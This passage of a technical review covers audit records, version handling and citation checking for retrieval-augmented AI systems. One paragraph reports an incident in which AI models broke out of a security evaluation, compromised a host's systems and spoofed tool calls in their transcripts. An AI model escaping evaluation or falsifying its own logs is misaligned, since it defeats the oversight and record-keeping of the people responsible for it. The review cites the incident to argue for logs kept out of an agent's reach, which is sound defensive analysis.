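The gap for bypassed events is the hardest to close. A second search that never went through the logger leaves no broken hash behind. Brömme suggests measuring coverage against an independent list of events that should have produced a record:

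*C* = *M* / *N*,

where *N* is the number of expected events and *M* the number of those for which a valid record exists. Suppose the bank's payment system lists 400 fees that the agent posted in July, and the lineage store has records for 388 of them. Coverage is then 0.97, and the bank knows which 12 to look into. The figure *N* has to come from the payment system. If the bank counted expected events from the lineage store, the 12 missing ones would vanish from both numbers and coverage would be a perfect 1.

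The method works for payments because a separate system records them anyway. Searches may have no second count unless the search service keeps its own log. Even full coverage leaves out anything nobody thought to expect. Brömme's model is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested whether the ratio gives useful warnings in a running system.

Who writes the record matters as much as how well someone protects it afterwards. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a security evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. A hash would protect a false entry as well as a true one. Kainan and Hershman therefore want session logs kept out of the agent's reach, and Brömme wants separate people or components to run the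 agents, keep the evidence and audit it. In the bank's case, the search service and the payment tool should write their own entries rather than rely on the agent's account.

A valid record can also be nearly empty. Kainan and Hershman's format makes optional both the fields for the language model and the list of policies and other documents that informed the work. An operator could therefore sign a statement that passes every check but names no sources. Their paper describes the design but does not report it in operation.

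### What ContextNest adds, and how well it works

*ContextNest* focuses on the identity of document versions, the part of the record that ordinary logs handle worst. Besides the chain for each document, the system writes a checkpoint every time someone publishes a document. Each checkpoint lists the current version and chain hash of every published document and includes the hash of the previous checkpoint.

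Whenever an agent reads a document, the system logs the document's address, version, author and last edit, along with the time of access and the current checkpoint. Suppose publishing version 4 of the fee policy on 1 July created checkpoint 58, but an agent read version 3 on 3 July. The log would list version 3 at checkpoint 58, while checkpoint 58 itself lists version 4. An auditor could tell from those two entries alone that the agent had read an outdated policy. This works only if the search returns a version with every passage, which requires an index that stores versions.

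The *ContextNest* log leaves out the rewritten query, the rejected candidates, the final context and the model. The paper defines traceability as a record of exactly the context that informed an output, but its software passes documents to the agent without controlling how the agent uses them. If the agent's code drops the last three documents, the log still lists them. In terms of the five relations, the log establishes what the system retrieved, but a team still has to store the final context to establish what the model was shown.

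Data from live services needs separate treatment, because a stock price or a ticket queue will have changed by the time of an audit. *ContextNest* can keep a copy of what the agent fetched, which its designers argue would let an auditor reconstruct the evidence six months later. But by default the system deletes these copies after 30 days unless someone promotes or pins them, so an operator who expects audits after six months has to change the setting.

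The published tests are small. In one, the researchers wrote 30 questions about facts that had changed between an archived and a current version of a document. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered from whatever each method returned, and another model graded the answers. *ContextNest*'s selection by tags got 97 percent right. Keyword search got 93 percent when it covered archived versions too, and 90 percent when it covered only current versions. Each score is just one answer below the one before it, and the search that could return outdated text did slightly better than the one that could not. One wrong answer clearly came from an archived document. At least one other occurred because search missed the right document, which the tags led to by construction. The test shows that outdated text can cause wrong answers, but it does not measure how often this happens.

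*ContextNest* describes a planned test of tamper detection against six kinds of attack, but the results have not yet been reported. The paper acknowledges that someone with write access can change both the content and the hashes. The system would need regular outside copies of its checkpoint hashes to guard against this.

### What do four large vendors provide?

An organisation that rents its retrieval service depends on what the vendor exposes. All four vendors in *Beyond Training*, the September 2026 review described earlier, attribute their sources but offer no cryptographic proof of origin. Amazon returns a source address with each retrieved document, Anthropic and Google generate citations for passages, and OpenAI tags web and file search results with their sources. The review is based on documentation from 22 May, with less detail on Amazon than on the others.

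A customer can therefore see which address a passage came from, but has no proof that the stored text still matches what they uploaded. The review rates retrieval logging as deployable today, a rating that requires only that some commercial feature be in use. It then assesses how well the feature would protect against four kinds of adversary, each at three levels of skill. Of these twelve cases, it judges the protection adequate in none, partial in four and inadequate in two, and considers the other six not applicable.

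Anthropic and Google already sign their models' reasoning so that their servers can detect changes when a customer sends it back in a later request. These signatures don't cover the documents behind the reasoning, but they show that signing at this scale is practical.

A customer can fill part of the gap without the vendor's help. The bank could hash every chunk before uploading it, combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, and store the root with the date of the index snapshot. When the service returns a passage, the bank hashes the text and checks it against the tree. This works if the bank does its own chunking and the service returns chunks unchanged. If the vendor splits the documents and returns its own excerpts, their hashes won't match any in the tree.

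The vendors' own logs are a poor substitute because they are kept for other purposes and only for a limited time. According to the review, OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, and the retention period for Google's standard tier is 90 days. If a customer disputed a fee after four months, both sets of logs would normally have been deleted.

### Why the same request may give a different answer

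With a full record, the bank can attempt a replay by running the request of 3 July again, but three kinds of variation may interfere.

Search is one of them. Comparing a query with every embedding in a large index takes too long, so most systems use an approximate method. A common one, HNSW, links each embedding to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the query, stopping early. The links depend on the order in which the documents entered the index, so if the bank rebuilds its index from identical documents, the search may follow different links and return different passages.

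*ContextNest* tests whether repeating a question retrieves the same documents, using a set of 1,060 synthetic documents. The researchers ran 50 questions 20 times each, retrieving three documents per run. Keyword search always returned the same three for a given question, while HNSW search varied on 40 of the 50 questions. The average overlap between two HNSW runs was 0.61, measured as the number of documents they shared divided by the number of distinct documents they returned between them. Two runs that share two of their three documents score 0.5, so a typical pair shared two or three.

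The researchers set the search to stop very early and rebuilt the index with the documents in a new order after every five runs. The test therefore provides little evidence about repeated searches of one unchanged index, but it shows why a bank that wants to repeat a search should keep the index file itself. The documents alone may not be enough to recreate it.

Arithmetic inside the model is another source of variation. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order of operations can slightly change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the group can change the order of the additions. This usually doesn't affect the answer, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can reverse their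 ranking, and every later token then follows from different text. This probably accounts for some of the variation that Lin and colleagues measured with random sampling switched off.

The model may also have changed. Providers let customers request a model by a general name, and can later move that name to a newer release or withdraw the old release. Kainan and Hershman use separate fields for the model requested and the model used, and in their example the second is a dated release of the first. Even with a dated name, the customer has to trust the provider about which model ran. *Beyond Training* found no vendor that issues a certificate binding an output to its input and to the exact model that produced it.

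If the bank replays the request and gets "$25", that does not prove the old record false, because the provider may have updated the model. If 50 out of 50 replays give "$35", the recorded inputs reliably produce that answer, though the model might give the same figure without the passage. When the bank replays an agent, the test system should return the recorded result of each tool call instead of running the tool again, or the replay will post a second fee to the customer's account.

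A bank that stored the exact context can establish what the model was shown on 3 July even if the index, the model and the provider are all gone. If it can only rerun the search, it has to argue that a new search would find what the old one found. When the storage budget is limited, saving the exact context should therefore take priority over saving index snapshots, which are mainly useful for explaining why a search missed something.

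### How much space does the record take?

Suppose the bank's assistant handles 50,000 requests a day, each with a context of 20,000 tokens, which is in the range of the compliance system described earlier. At about 4 bytes of English text per token, the components of one record are:

| Component | Assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Exact context | 20,000 tokens | 80 KB |
| Answer | 500 tokens | 2 KB |
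| Candidates | 100 chunks at 60 bytes for identifier and score | 6 KB |
| Settings, versions and identifiers | | 2 KB |
| Tamper-evident event log | 10 events at 512 bytes | 5 KB |
| Total | | 95 KB |

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes per event for small synthetic events. At 95 KB per request, the bank stores 4.75 GB a day, or about 1.7 TB a year before compression. If storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month, keeping a year of records costs about $35 a month.

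The bank can save most of that by storing each version of a chunk once. The request record then replaces the 80 KB context with 30 chunk identifiers and their hashes (about 3 KB) and the user's question (1 KB), which reduces the total to 19 KB per request, or about 350 GB a year. However, the bank can rebuild the context only while the chunk archive, the prompt versions and the assembly code all survive. A hash of the original context takes almost no space and lets the bank check that it has rebuilt the same text.

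Agents increase storage needs because they call the model many times per task. If each task takes 40 model calls and the bank stores an 80 KB context for every call, one task takes 3.2 MB, and 50,000 tasks a day add up to about 58 TB a year. Most of that data is repeated, since each context contains much of the one before. The bank can remove the repetition and still reconstruct each exact context if it stores every message, passage and tool result once and keeps an ordered list of the items used in each call.

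For a bank, the more serious problem is likely to be the content itself. Stored contexts contain customers' questions, account details and internal documents, so the bank needs to protect them and eventually delete them. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so that an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys. The bank can later make a record unreadable by destroying its key, but only if it also destroys the batch key from which the event keys are derived, because anyone who holds the batch key can compute the event key again.

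## What happens when documents change but the index lags or mixes versions?

A complete, tamper-evident record of the 3 July answer would not have kept the bank's customer from paying $10 too much. The model correctly repeated a passage from a genuine policy, but that policy had expired two days earlier.

### Four separate failures

The bank's index contained a stale chunk, which is a chunk that a search can still return after its source has been replaced, corrected or withdrawn. For eight days, a search for the late fee could find version 3 but nothing newer.

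Versions can also mix in one context. If the bank had added version 4 on 1 July without removing version 3, a search could have returned both, giving the model "$35" and "$25" together. Mixing is harder to notice when the chunks don't contradict each other. The model might combine the new fee with the old grace period and state a rule that no version contained.

Deleting a document doesn't necessarily delete its chunks from the index. Xu and colleagues treat deletions as changes that a pipeline has to ingest, like new files, and pass on to the index. A program that only looks for new and modified files will miss deletions. A bank's assistant can then cite a policy that the bank has withdrawn, and a reader who follows the citation finds a dead link.

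A partial refresh can leave new text beside old embeddings. Suppose version 4 adds an exemption for student accounts, and the indexing program overwrites the chunk's text but crashes before it computes the new embedding. A search for the student exemption may now miss the chunk, because it still relies on the old paragraph's embedding. A search for the late fee finds the chunk and returns the new text, so the refresh would appear to have worked in a quick check.

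Something similar happens if a team changes embedding models but converts only part of the index, because vectors from two models are not comparable. Xu and colleagues recommend retesting the embeddings, the search and the final answers whenever the embedding model changes.

### Why can't similarity search tell versions apart?

Most embedding searches rank chunks by cosine similarity. For a question with embedding *q* and a chunk with embedding *c*, this is

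sim(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖),

which is close to 1 when the two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. The formula has no term for time. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days", where both versions are almost equally similar to the question. One will still rank slightly higher, but because of its wording and not because it is in force.

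Putting a date in the question may not be enough to retrieve the right version. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026), a paper on legal retrieval, gives the example of someone who asks whether Brazil's constitution included a right to housing in 1999. It didn't, because an amendment added housing to the list of social rights in 2000. But the versions that mention housing probably match the question best, and they all date from 2000 or later.

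Amended documents are especially difficult because most of their wording survives each change. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) added the time gap between question and document to the ranking, which improved a standard measure of ranking quality by up to 28.6 percent.

Keyword search has the same weakness. For *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a search engine over current and historical versions of Wikipedia articles. The top five results included a document with the current answer for 87 percent of questions and one with an outdated answer for 88 percent.

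### What was in force, and what could the system have retrieved?

An index needs dates for two periods to separate versions. A chunk's valid time is the period when its document version is in force, and its index time is the period when the index holds the chunk. The table gives both for the fee policy, with invented starting dates for version 3.

| Version | Late fee | Valid from | Valid until | Indexed from | Indexed until |
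|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $35 | 1 January | 1 July | 3 January | 9 July |
| 4 | $25 | 1 July | Open | 9 July | Open |

Each period includes its first date and excludes its last, so only version 4 is in force on 1 July. An "as-of" query selects the rows whose period contains a given day. The bank needs two such queries:

```sql
-- What was in force on this day?
SELECT version, fee FROM fee_chunks
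WHERE valid_from <= :day AND :day < valid_to;

-- What could the system have retrieved on this day?
SELECT version, fee FROM fee_chunks
WHERE indexed_from <= :day AND :day < indexed_to;
```

For 30 June, both queries return version 3, and for 9 July, both return version 4. For 3 July, the first query returns version 4 and the second returns version 3. The queries disagree from 1 to 8 July, so answers about late fees from those eight days may be wrong.

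An exposed answer can still be correct. If a customer asked on 3 July about a fee charged in June, "$35" was right. After the refresh, the assistant can make the opposite mistake. If a customer disputes a June fee on 10 July and the bank has deleted version 3, the assistant finds only "$25". *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the old version of an amended rule stays correct for the period it covered.

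The retrieval system *post-graph-rag* (2026) stores both periods and labels the second "belief time". It keeps a superseded entry and records when the system stopped using it. An operator can then reconstruct what the system would have answered before someone indexed a correction, which is usually what the operator has to explain afterwards.

Backdated changes complicate this. Suppose the bank decides on 20 July that the $25 fee applies from 15 June. If someone overwrites the dates in the table, an answer of "$35" given on 20 June will look like an error, although it matched everything the bank had published by then. The bank therefore has to keep both the old and new dates and record when it adopted each. The query then takes two dates, one for when the fee applied and one for which version of the records to use. For the fee in force on 20 June, the records as they stood on 20 June give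 $35, and the records of 21 July give $25.

*A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) reports that four common vector databases, Pinecone, Weaviate, Chroma and Qdrant, cannot answer such a two-date query. Some offer basic version tracking or soft deletion, which hides an entry without erasing it. In many systems, a team can store the dates as ordinary metadata, but the team must then maintain the history itself. *WorldDB* (2026), a memory system for agents, supports both periods natively and lets a query specify a date for either.

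If a search picks the five most similar chunks and then removes the expired ones, it may remove all five, and the valid chunk in sixth place never reaches the model. *LiveVectorLake* (2026) avoids this by filtering out invalid chunks before ranking the rest. Its historical queries take one to two seconds, compared with 50 to 100 milliseconds for current ones.

*LiveVectorLake* uses the same date to load a past snapshot and to filter it. For 3 July, it would load an index that contained only version 3, so it could not find the policy in force that day. To find that policy, the bank would have to load a later snapshot and filter for 3 July.

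### VersionRAG

*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) stores versions and changes explicitly instead of inferring them during search. It builds a graph with five levels: categories, documents, versions, content and changes. Links between versions record their order, and each content entry points to the embeddings of that version's chunks.

During indexing, a language model reads the first pages of each file to find its title and version, and groups versions of the same document. The system takes documented changes from software developers' published changelogs. To find undocumented changes, a program compares consecutive versions line by line, and a language model describes the differences. The index can then return a change as a search result, even if no document mentions it.

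A language model classifies each question as being about content, the available versions or changes. If the question names a version, the system searches only that version's chunks.

In one of the paper's examples, a developer asks how stable the Node.js function `assert.CallTracker` is in version 15.14.0. Plain RAG retrieves similar passages from versions 14.21.3, 15.14.0 and 16.20.2. Only the 16.20.2 passage marks the function as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop using it. The correct passage is in the context, but the other passages mislead the model. VersionRAG would give the model only the text for 15.14.0.

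Huwiler and colleagues wrote 100 questions about 34 files of software documentation. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and the researchers reviewed its grades by hand. With DeepSeek-R1 70B as the language model, the number of correct answers was:

| Type of question | Questions | Plain RAG | VersionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple content | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Complex content | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Content of a named version | 20 | 11 | 20 |
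| Which versions exist | 20 | 7 | 20 |
| Documented changes | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Undocumented changes | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 90 |

The first 40 questions do not depend on the version. On the other 60, plain RAG answered 23 correctly and VersionRAG answered 54, a larger gap than the totals suggest. GraphRAG, which builds a general graph of things mentioned in the documents, scored 64 overall.

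The comparison doesn't include plain RAG with a simple filter on version numbers, which would probably have fixed many of the errors on named versions while using far fewer resources than a graph. The graph seems more valuable for undocumented changes, where plain RAG has nothing to retrieve, but that result is based on ten questions.

Indexing with VersionRAG used 186,000 input tokens, cost $0.17 and took 25 minutes, while GraphRAG used 2.97 million input tokens, cost $6.67 and took more than five hours. The 97 percent saving the paper reports is relative to GraphRAG. VersionRAG costs more than plain RAG, which most teams already have and which needs no language model for indexing.

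The advantage also depends on the model. With the much smaller Llama 3 8B, VersionRAG scored 55 and plain RAG 47, and each answered 8 of the 20 questions about named versions. All the models are now old, and a newer one might classify questions or handle mixed passages better.

VersionRAG's main limitation for the bank is that it handles version numbers but not calendar dates. It could find the fee in version 4, but it can't determine that version 4 was in force on 3 July. It also relies on the version appearing in a file's first pages, and many internal documents have it only in the filename.

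### What does an outdated passage do to an answer?

Ouyang and colleagues tested how outdated passages affect answers, using 10,000 questions drawn from facts that changed between Wikipedia snapshots. They gave a correct answer 1 point, an admission of uncertainty 0 and a wrong answer −1, and reported the average as a percentage. With one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.7. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, its score fell to 67.0, and the share of wrong answers rose from 4 to 14 percent. Irrelevant passages did little harm, and even with six of them the model scored 88.0.

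The prompt already included the current date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prefer the newest information. The order of the passages also mattered. Given one current and one outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.9 when the current passage came first and 61.0 when it came second. Qwen 2.5 7B did better with the outdated passage first, scoring 61.5 compared with 7.8 in the other order. Sorting passages by date may therefore improve results for some models but not others.

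These models date from 2024, but newer ones show a similar weakness. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed in medicine, law, software or platform policy. They first asked each question without retrieval, then repeated those answered correctly with an outdated document in the context. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The documents were based on official guidance that had since changed, and nobody had planted or altered them.

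When the prompt did not tell the model to trust the document, an outdated document overturned 30 percent of a Llama model's correct answers and 37 percent of a Qwen model's. When the prompt explicitly told the model to follow the document, these figures rose to 66 and 75 percent. RAG prompts commonly tell the model to rely on the retrieved passages, so the higher figures may be closer to practice. That instruction is useful when the passage is current, and the models followed current documents in 97 to 100 percent of trials.

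In another test, Ahmed and colleagues kept a document fixed and changed only the date on which the model had to answer. Across 50 reversals, the dates alone had little effect. Once the prompt also stated when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in either 47 or all 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

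A pipeline can use this result by adding a line such as "in force until 30 June" to each passage, which would probably help with mixed versions and questions about the past. The line would not have helped the bank on 3 July unless the end date had reached the index before version 4 did. A stale index usually lacks the end date for the same reason it lacks the new version.

Sobhani and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 3,050 questions about Bangladeshi customs rules issued between 1969 and 2025. The best average accuracy was 68.5 percent, but the best score was 26.7 percent on the 116 questions that opened with a statement from the wrong version. The scoring was strict, since an answer with the wrong date usually received no credit, and many documents mix Bangla with English. Still, the models were much better at finding the right version than at rejecting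 a wrong one.

Sobhani and colleagues found that models often gave a confident answer from training instead of following the official text, while Ahmed and colleagues found that models followed current documents almost every time. The customs texts are longer and harder to read, which may explain the difference. Neither study's models could reliably detect that the search had supplied the wrong version.

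### When the text stays the same but its effect changes

A document's practical meaning can change without any edit. Article 5, item LVII, of Brazil's constitution protects the presumption of innocence, and its wording has not changed since 1988. de Martim traces how the courts changed its effect. A 1991 ruling allowed a sentence to begin after a second court confirmed the conviction, even if further appeals remained. A 2009 ruling required a final judgment first, a 2016 ruling reversed that, and in 2019 the Supreme Federal Court restored the 2009 position. In 2024 it allowed immediate imprisonment after jury verdicts, based on a different clause.

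An index of the constitution would have held the correct text throughout, with a matching hash and a current version number, but an answer based on the 2016 ruling would still have been wrong in 2020. De Martim's solution is to record a binding ruling as an event, just like an amendment. Each event ends one state of the rule and begins another, so valid time applies to the interpretation as well as the wording.

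de Martim proposes five criteria for whether a retrieval system makes a rule traceable:

- It can identify the law, amendment or ruling that produced the current state of the provision.
- It can list every event that changed the provision's text or effect, in order, from enactment to the date in question.
- It returns the history of the wording together with the history of the rulings, so that a user can see where they diverge.
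- It stores provisions, versions, interpretations and events separately enough to trace each legal claim in an answer to the ones that support it.
- It gives sources, dates, authorities and events stable identifiers, so that someone can check the chain against the official records.

In the Brazilian case, a system that returned only the 1988 text would fail the second and third criteria. One that returned the latest ruling without the earlier ones would still fail the second. De Martim calls failure to meet these criteria "causal opacity", where the causes are official acts rather than influences on the model's answer.

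A second set of criteria concerns time. The system should return the text that was in force on a given date, or report that there was none, and never silently substitute the current version. It should also distinguish the date a rule took legal effect from the date it was officially recorded.

The paper develops these criteria from legal theory and does not test existing systems against them. Meeting them would be expensive because legal experts would have to enter and maintain the events. The same problem arises outside courts. If the bank's compliance department announces by email that "late" now means five days after the due date, the text of the fee policy stays the same but the correct answer changes.

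### What does each remedy miss?

Each of the common remedies addresses only some of these failures.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable version identifiers | Citations and logs point to the exact text | A search can still return the wrong version |
| Deletion markers | Search skips withdrawn chunks | Copies in other documents, summaries and agents' memories |
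| Change-triggered refresh | The index lags for minutes instead of days | Missed signals, and rules that change without a file changing |
| Index snapshots | Staff can examine what a past search could return | The live index can still be stale |
| Freshness filters | Newer versions rank higher | Old rules still in force, and questions about the past |

Deletion markers preserve the text for later investigations, so they aren't enough if the bank has a legal duty to erase it. A help page that repeats the old fee needs its own marker, because withdrawing the policy doesn't affect the page.

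A refresh that runs as soon as a source signals a change can make a new rule available too early. If the bank published version 4 on 24 June and indexed it within minutes, the assistant could quote the $25 fee a week before it applied. The refresh therefore needs to store the rule's start date, and the search needs to filter by it.

Snapshots can prevent partial refreshes if the team builds and checks a complete new index before switching search to it. But de Martim warns against putting every snapshot into one searchable index. Most provisions don't change between versions, so the results would fill with copies of the same text.

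Lowering the scores of older documents can push current documents out of the top results along with outdated ones. When Ouyang and colleagues did this, the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88 to 50 percent, and the share with a current one fell from 87 to 70 percent. Ahmed and colleagues combined relevance, recency and signs that a document had been replaced, which reduced the rate of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate.

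A document's date is also a poor guide to when its facts were true. *NuggetIndex* (2026) points out that a document from 2018 may state a fact that stayed true until 2022, while one from 2023 may describe events of 2020. If the bank's 2019 policy on account closures is still in force, a freshness filter could rank it below a newer blog post on the same subject.

The bank could have avoided the $35 charge by loading version 4 before 1 July with its start date, closing version 3 on the same date, and filtering by validity before ranking. This would have required someone to enter both dates correctly and, for the five-day rule that compliance announced by email, to realise that the email changed the policy.

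## Do the cited passages support what the answer says?

If the bank had loaded version 4 on time, the model would have received the right fee, but the assistant could still have misstated it or cited a page that doesn't mention late fees. A citation is correct when the cited passage supports the statement next to it. Checking this requires only the answer and the cited passages, so outside researchers can audit commercial products without seeing the provider's logs.

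### Splitting, pairing and judging

To check whether the cited passages support an answer, a person or program splits the answer into statements, usually one per sentence, and pairs each statement with the passages it cites. A judge then decides whether those passages support the statement. The judge may be a person, a general language model with written instructions, or an entailment model, which is a classifier trained to decide whether one text implies another.

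A sentence taken from an answer often can't be judged without its context. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) gives an example in which a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old." The judge first has to restore the full meaning: "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released."

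The judge then applies the test that Rashkin and colleagues call "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. A statement *s* passes if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the cited text. The source in the example gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It doesn't give his age, but a reader can work it out, so the statement passes. AIS doesn't assess the quality of the source, which is left to other measures, so a false statement can pass if a false source supports it.

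Current practice largely goes back to ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built to automate this kind of check. An entailment model φ receives some passages and a statement, and outputs 1 if the passages imply the statement and 0 if they don't. ALCE computes two scores from these outputs:

- Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages, joined together, fully support. A statement without a citation scores 0.
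- Citation precision is the share of citations that are not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone does not support the statement and the other cited passages still support it without that one. If the statement itself fails on recall, all its citations score 0.

For a statement *s* with a set of cited passages *C*, a passage *c* in that set is therefore irrelevant when

φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1.

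Suppose the bank's assistant gives an answer with three statements and three citations.

| Statement | Passages cited | Support | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The late fee is $25. | 1 (fee policy, version 4) and 2 (ways to pay) | Passage 1 alone is enough; passage 2 adds nothing | 1 | 1 for passage 1, 0 for passage 2 |
| 2. The bank charges it one day after the due date. | 3 (how the bank sets due dates) | None | 0 | 0 |
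| 3. Student accounts are exempt. | None | Nothing to check | 0 | No citation to score |

Recall is (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 1/3, and precision is also (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 1/3. Recall divides by the number of statements and precision by the number of citations, so the two match here by chance. Without the citation to passage 2, precision would rise to 1/2 and recall would stay at 1/3.

Statement 3 may well be true, and passage 1 may even contain the exemption. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a framework for auditing research assistants, measures missing citations with citation thoroughness, which is the number of correct citations divided by the number of statement–source pairs in which the source supports the statement. If passage 1 supports both statement 1 and statement 3, there are two such pairs and the answer cites one of them, so thoroughness is 1/2.

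A system can raise one ALCE score while lowering the other. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the citations that Llama 3.1 70B wrote for its own answers had 61.4 percent recall and 58.1 percent precision. When a smaller model added citations to the same answers, recall fell to 54.8 percent and precision rose to 65.9 percent.

An answer can score high on both and still not be useful. Gao and colleagues point out that a program could copy the top search result, cite it, and get almost perfect citation scores, so they score correctness separately. Correctness and citation quality can diverge widely, as in their 2023 results, which are now mainly of historical interest. In one test, ChatGPT answered a set of factual questions from memory, and a program then added the closest passage to each statement. The answers were almost as correct as those from ChatGPT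 with retrieval (38.3 and 40.4 percent), but their citation recall was 26.7 percent, compared with 73.6 percent.

### What have audits of recent systems found?

Deep-research agents run many searches and write a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 130 research questions, fetched the pages cited in the reports, and had a language model compare each statement with its page. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent of the pages were on the right topic. But only 39 percent (GPT-5 Mini) to 77 percent (Claude Opus 4.5) of the citations passed the factual check. A reader who clicks a link and skims the page would therefore miss most of the errors.

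Citations were worse when models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed fell from 78.6 to 16.7 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0 to 57.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the drop to information overload. Their scoring rule may also have contributed, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. If longer reports have longer stretches without citations, each citation has to support more sentences.

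Other audits of such agents give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a range of 78 to 94 percent from DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark that also supplied some of Onweller and colleagues' questions. The best system on another benchmark, DRACO, reached 65 percent for citation quality. The audits used different systems and scoring methods, so an organisation can't use one audit's rate as the baseline for its own tests.

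*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AI Overviews, the widely used generated summaries that appear above the search results, on 3,611 health questions in September 2026. The 3,474 usable overviews contained 24,060 statements, of which 12,175 had citations that the researchers could check. The classifier HallOumi found that the citations supported 47.1 percent of these statements. In one case that human coders confirmed, a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

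The 47.1 percent excludes another 4,996 factual statements that had no citation. Counting them as failures, as ALCE would, would lower the rate to about 33 percent. The questions came from a benchmark of conversations with AI systems and were longer than typical searches, but the main results also held for the shorter questions.

Physicians rated the citations of a medical assistant called CORA more highly. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. By majority vote, at least one citation supported the answer for 80.2 percent of the questions. This test is more lenient than Agnoli and colleagues' because an answer passes if a single source supports it. Of the individual sources, 60.6 percent supported the answer.

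The main figures for commercial legal tools come from an older preregistered evaluation cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). In that evaluation, retrieval-based research tools, some marketed as hallucination-free, hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries. The tools have probably changed a good deal since, so this range is not a current estimate.

Lawyers and litigants still file unsupported citations. *Commit or Abstain?* describes a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings admitted to using legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. The paper also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. This count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used such tools without a problem.

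### How reliable are the judges?

Agnoli and colleagues compared HallOumi with human coders on 100 statements. The coders labelled 67 statements as supported, and HallOumi labelled 54. Their labels differed on 19 statements, 16 of which only the coders labelled as supported. HallOumi therefore matched the coders on 51 of their 67 supported statements (76.1 percent) and 30 of their 33 unsupported ones (90.9 percent).

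These two rates are enough to correct the headline figure. If *p* is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should report

0.761 × *p* + 0.091 × (1 − *p*),

where 0.091 is the share of unsupported statements that it wrongly accepts. Setting this equal to the observed 0.471 gives *p* = 0.567, which matches the corrected estimate of 56.7 percent that Agnoli and colleagues publish. Because the correction depends on only 100 statements, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 45.3 to 68.6 percent. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they report no rate of agreement, so a reader can't correct their figures in the same way.

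Studies often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. HallOumi's kappa was 0.61. Gao and colleagues' entailment model had a kappa of 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision.

The judge's scores become less reliable if a team also uses them to improve the answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall score. On one dataset, this raised recall from 75.3 to 83.9 percent according to the judge, but only from 74.7 to 79.3 percent according to human raters. Nearly half of the automatic gain came from choosing answers that the judge scored too highly.

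#### Technical text and long pages

Model judges do worse when the cited passage is on the right topic but doesn't support the statement. Verma (2026) tested this in *Is this Citation on Point?* using real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs. He either replaced the cited case with an unrelated one or changed only the page number. He then gave 14 model configurations the legal paragraph and the text of the cited source, and asked whether the source supported the claim.

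The models caught 93 to 100 percent of the wrong cases. They caught only 37 to 61 percent of the wrong pages in court opinions, and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. Some of the misses may not be real errors, because a different page of the same case can support the claim by chance. Legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84 to 88 percent of the time.

One citation, for the principle that courts must analyse statements in context, was altered to point to a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and justified its decision by quoting a sentence about context that was not on the page. About two-thirds of the GPT-5 misses that Verma examined had an invented justification of this kind. An LLM judge's written explanation is therefore weak evidence unless someone checks that the quoted words appear in the passage.

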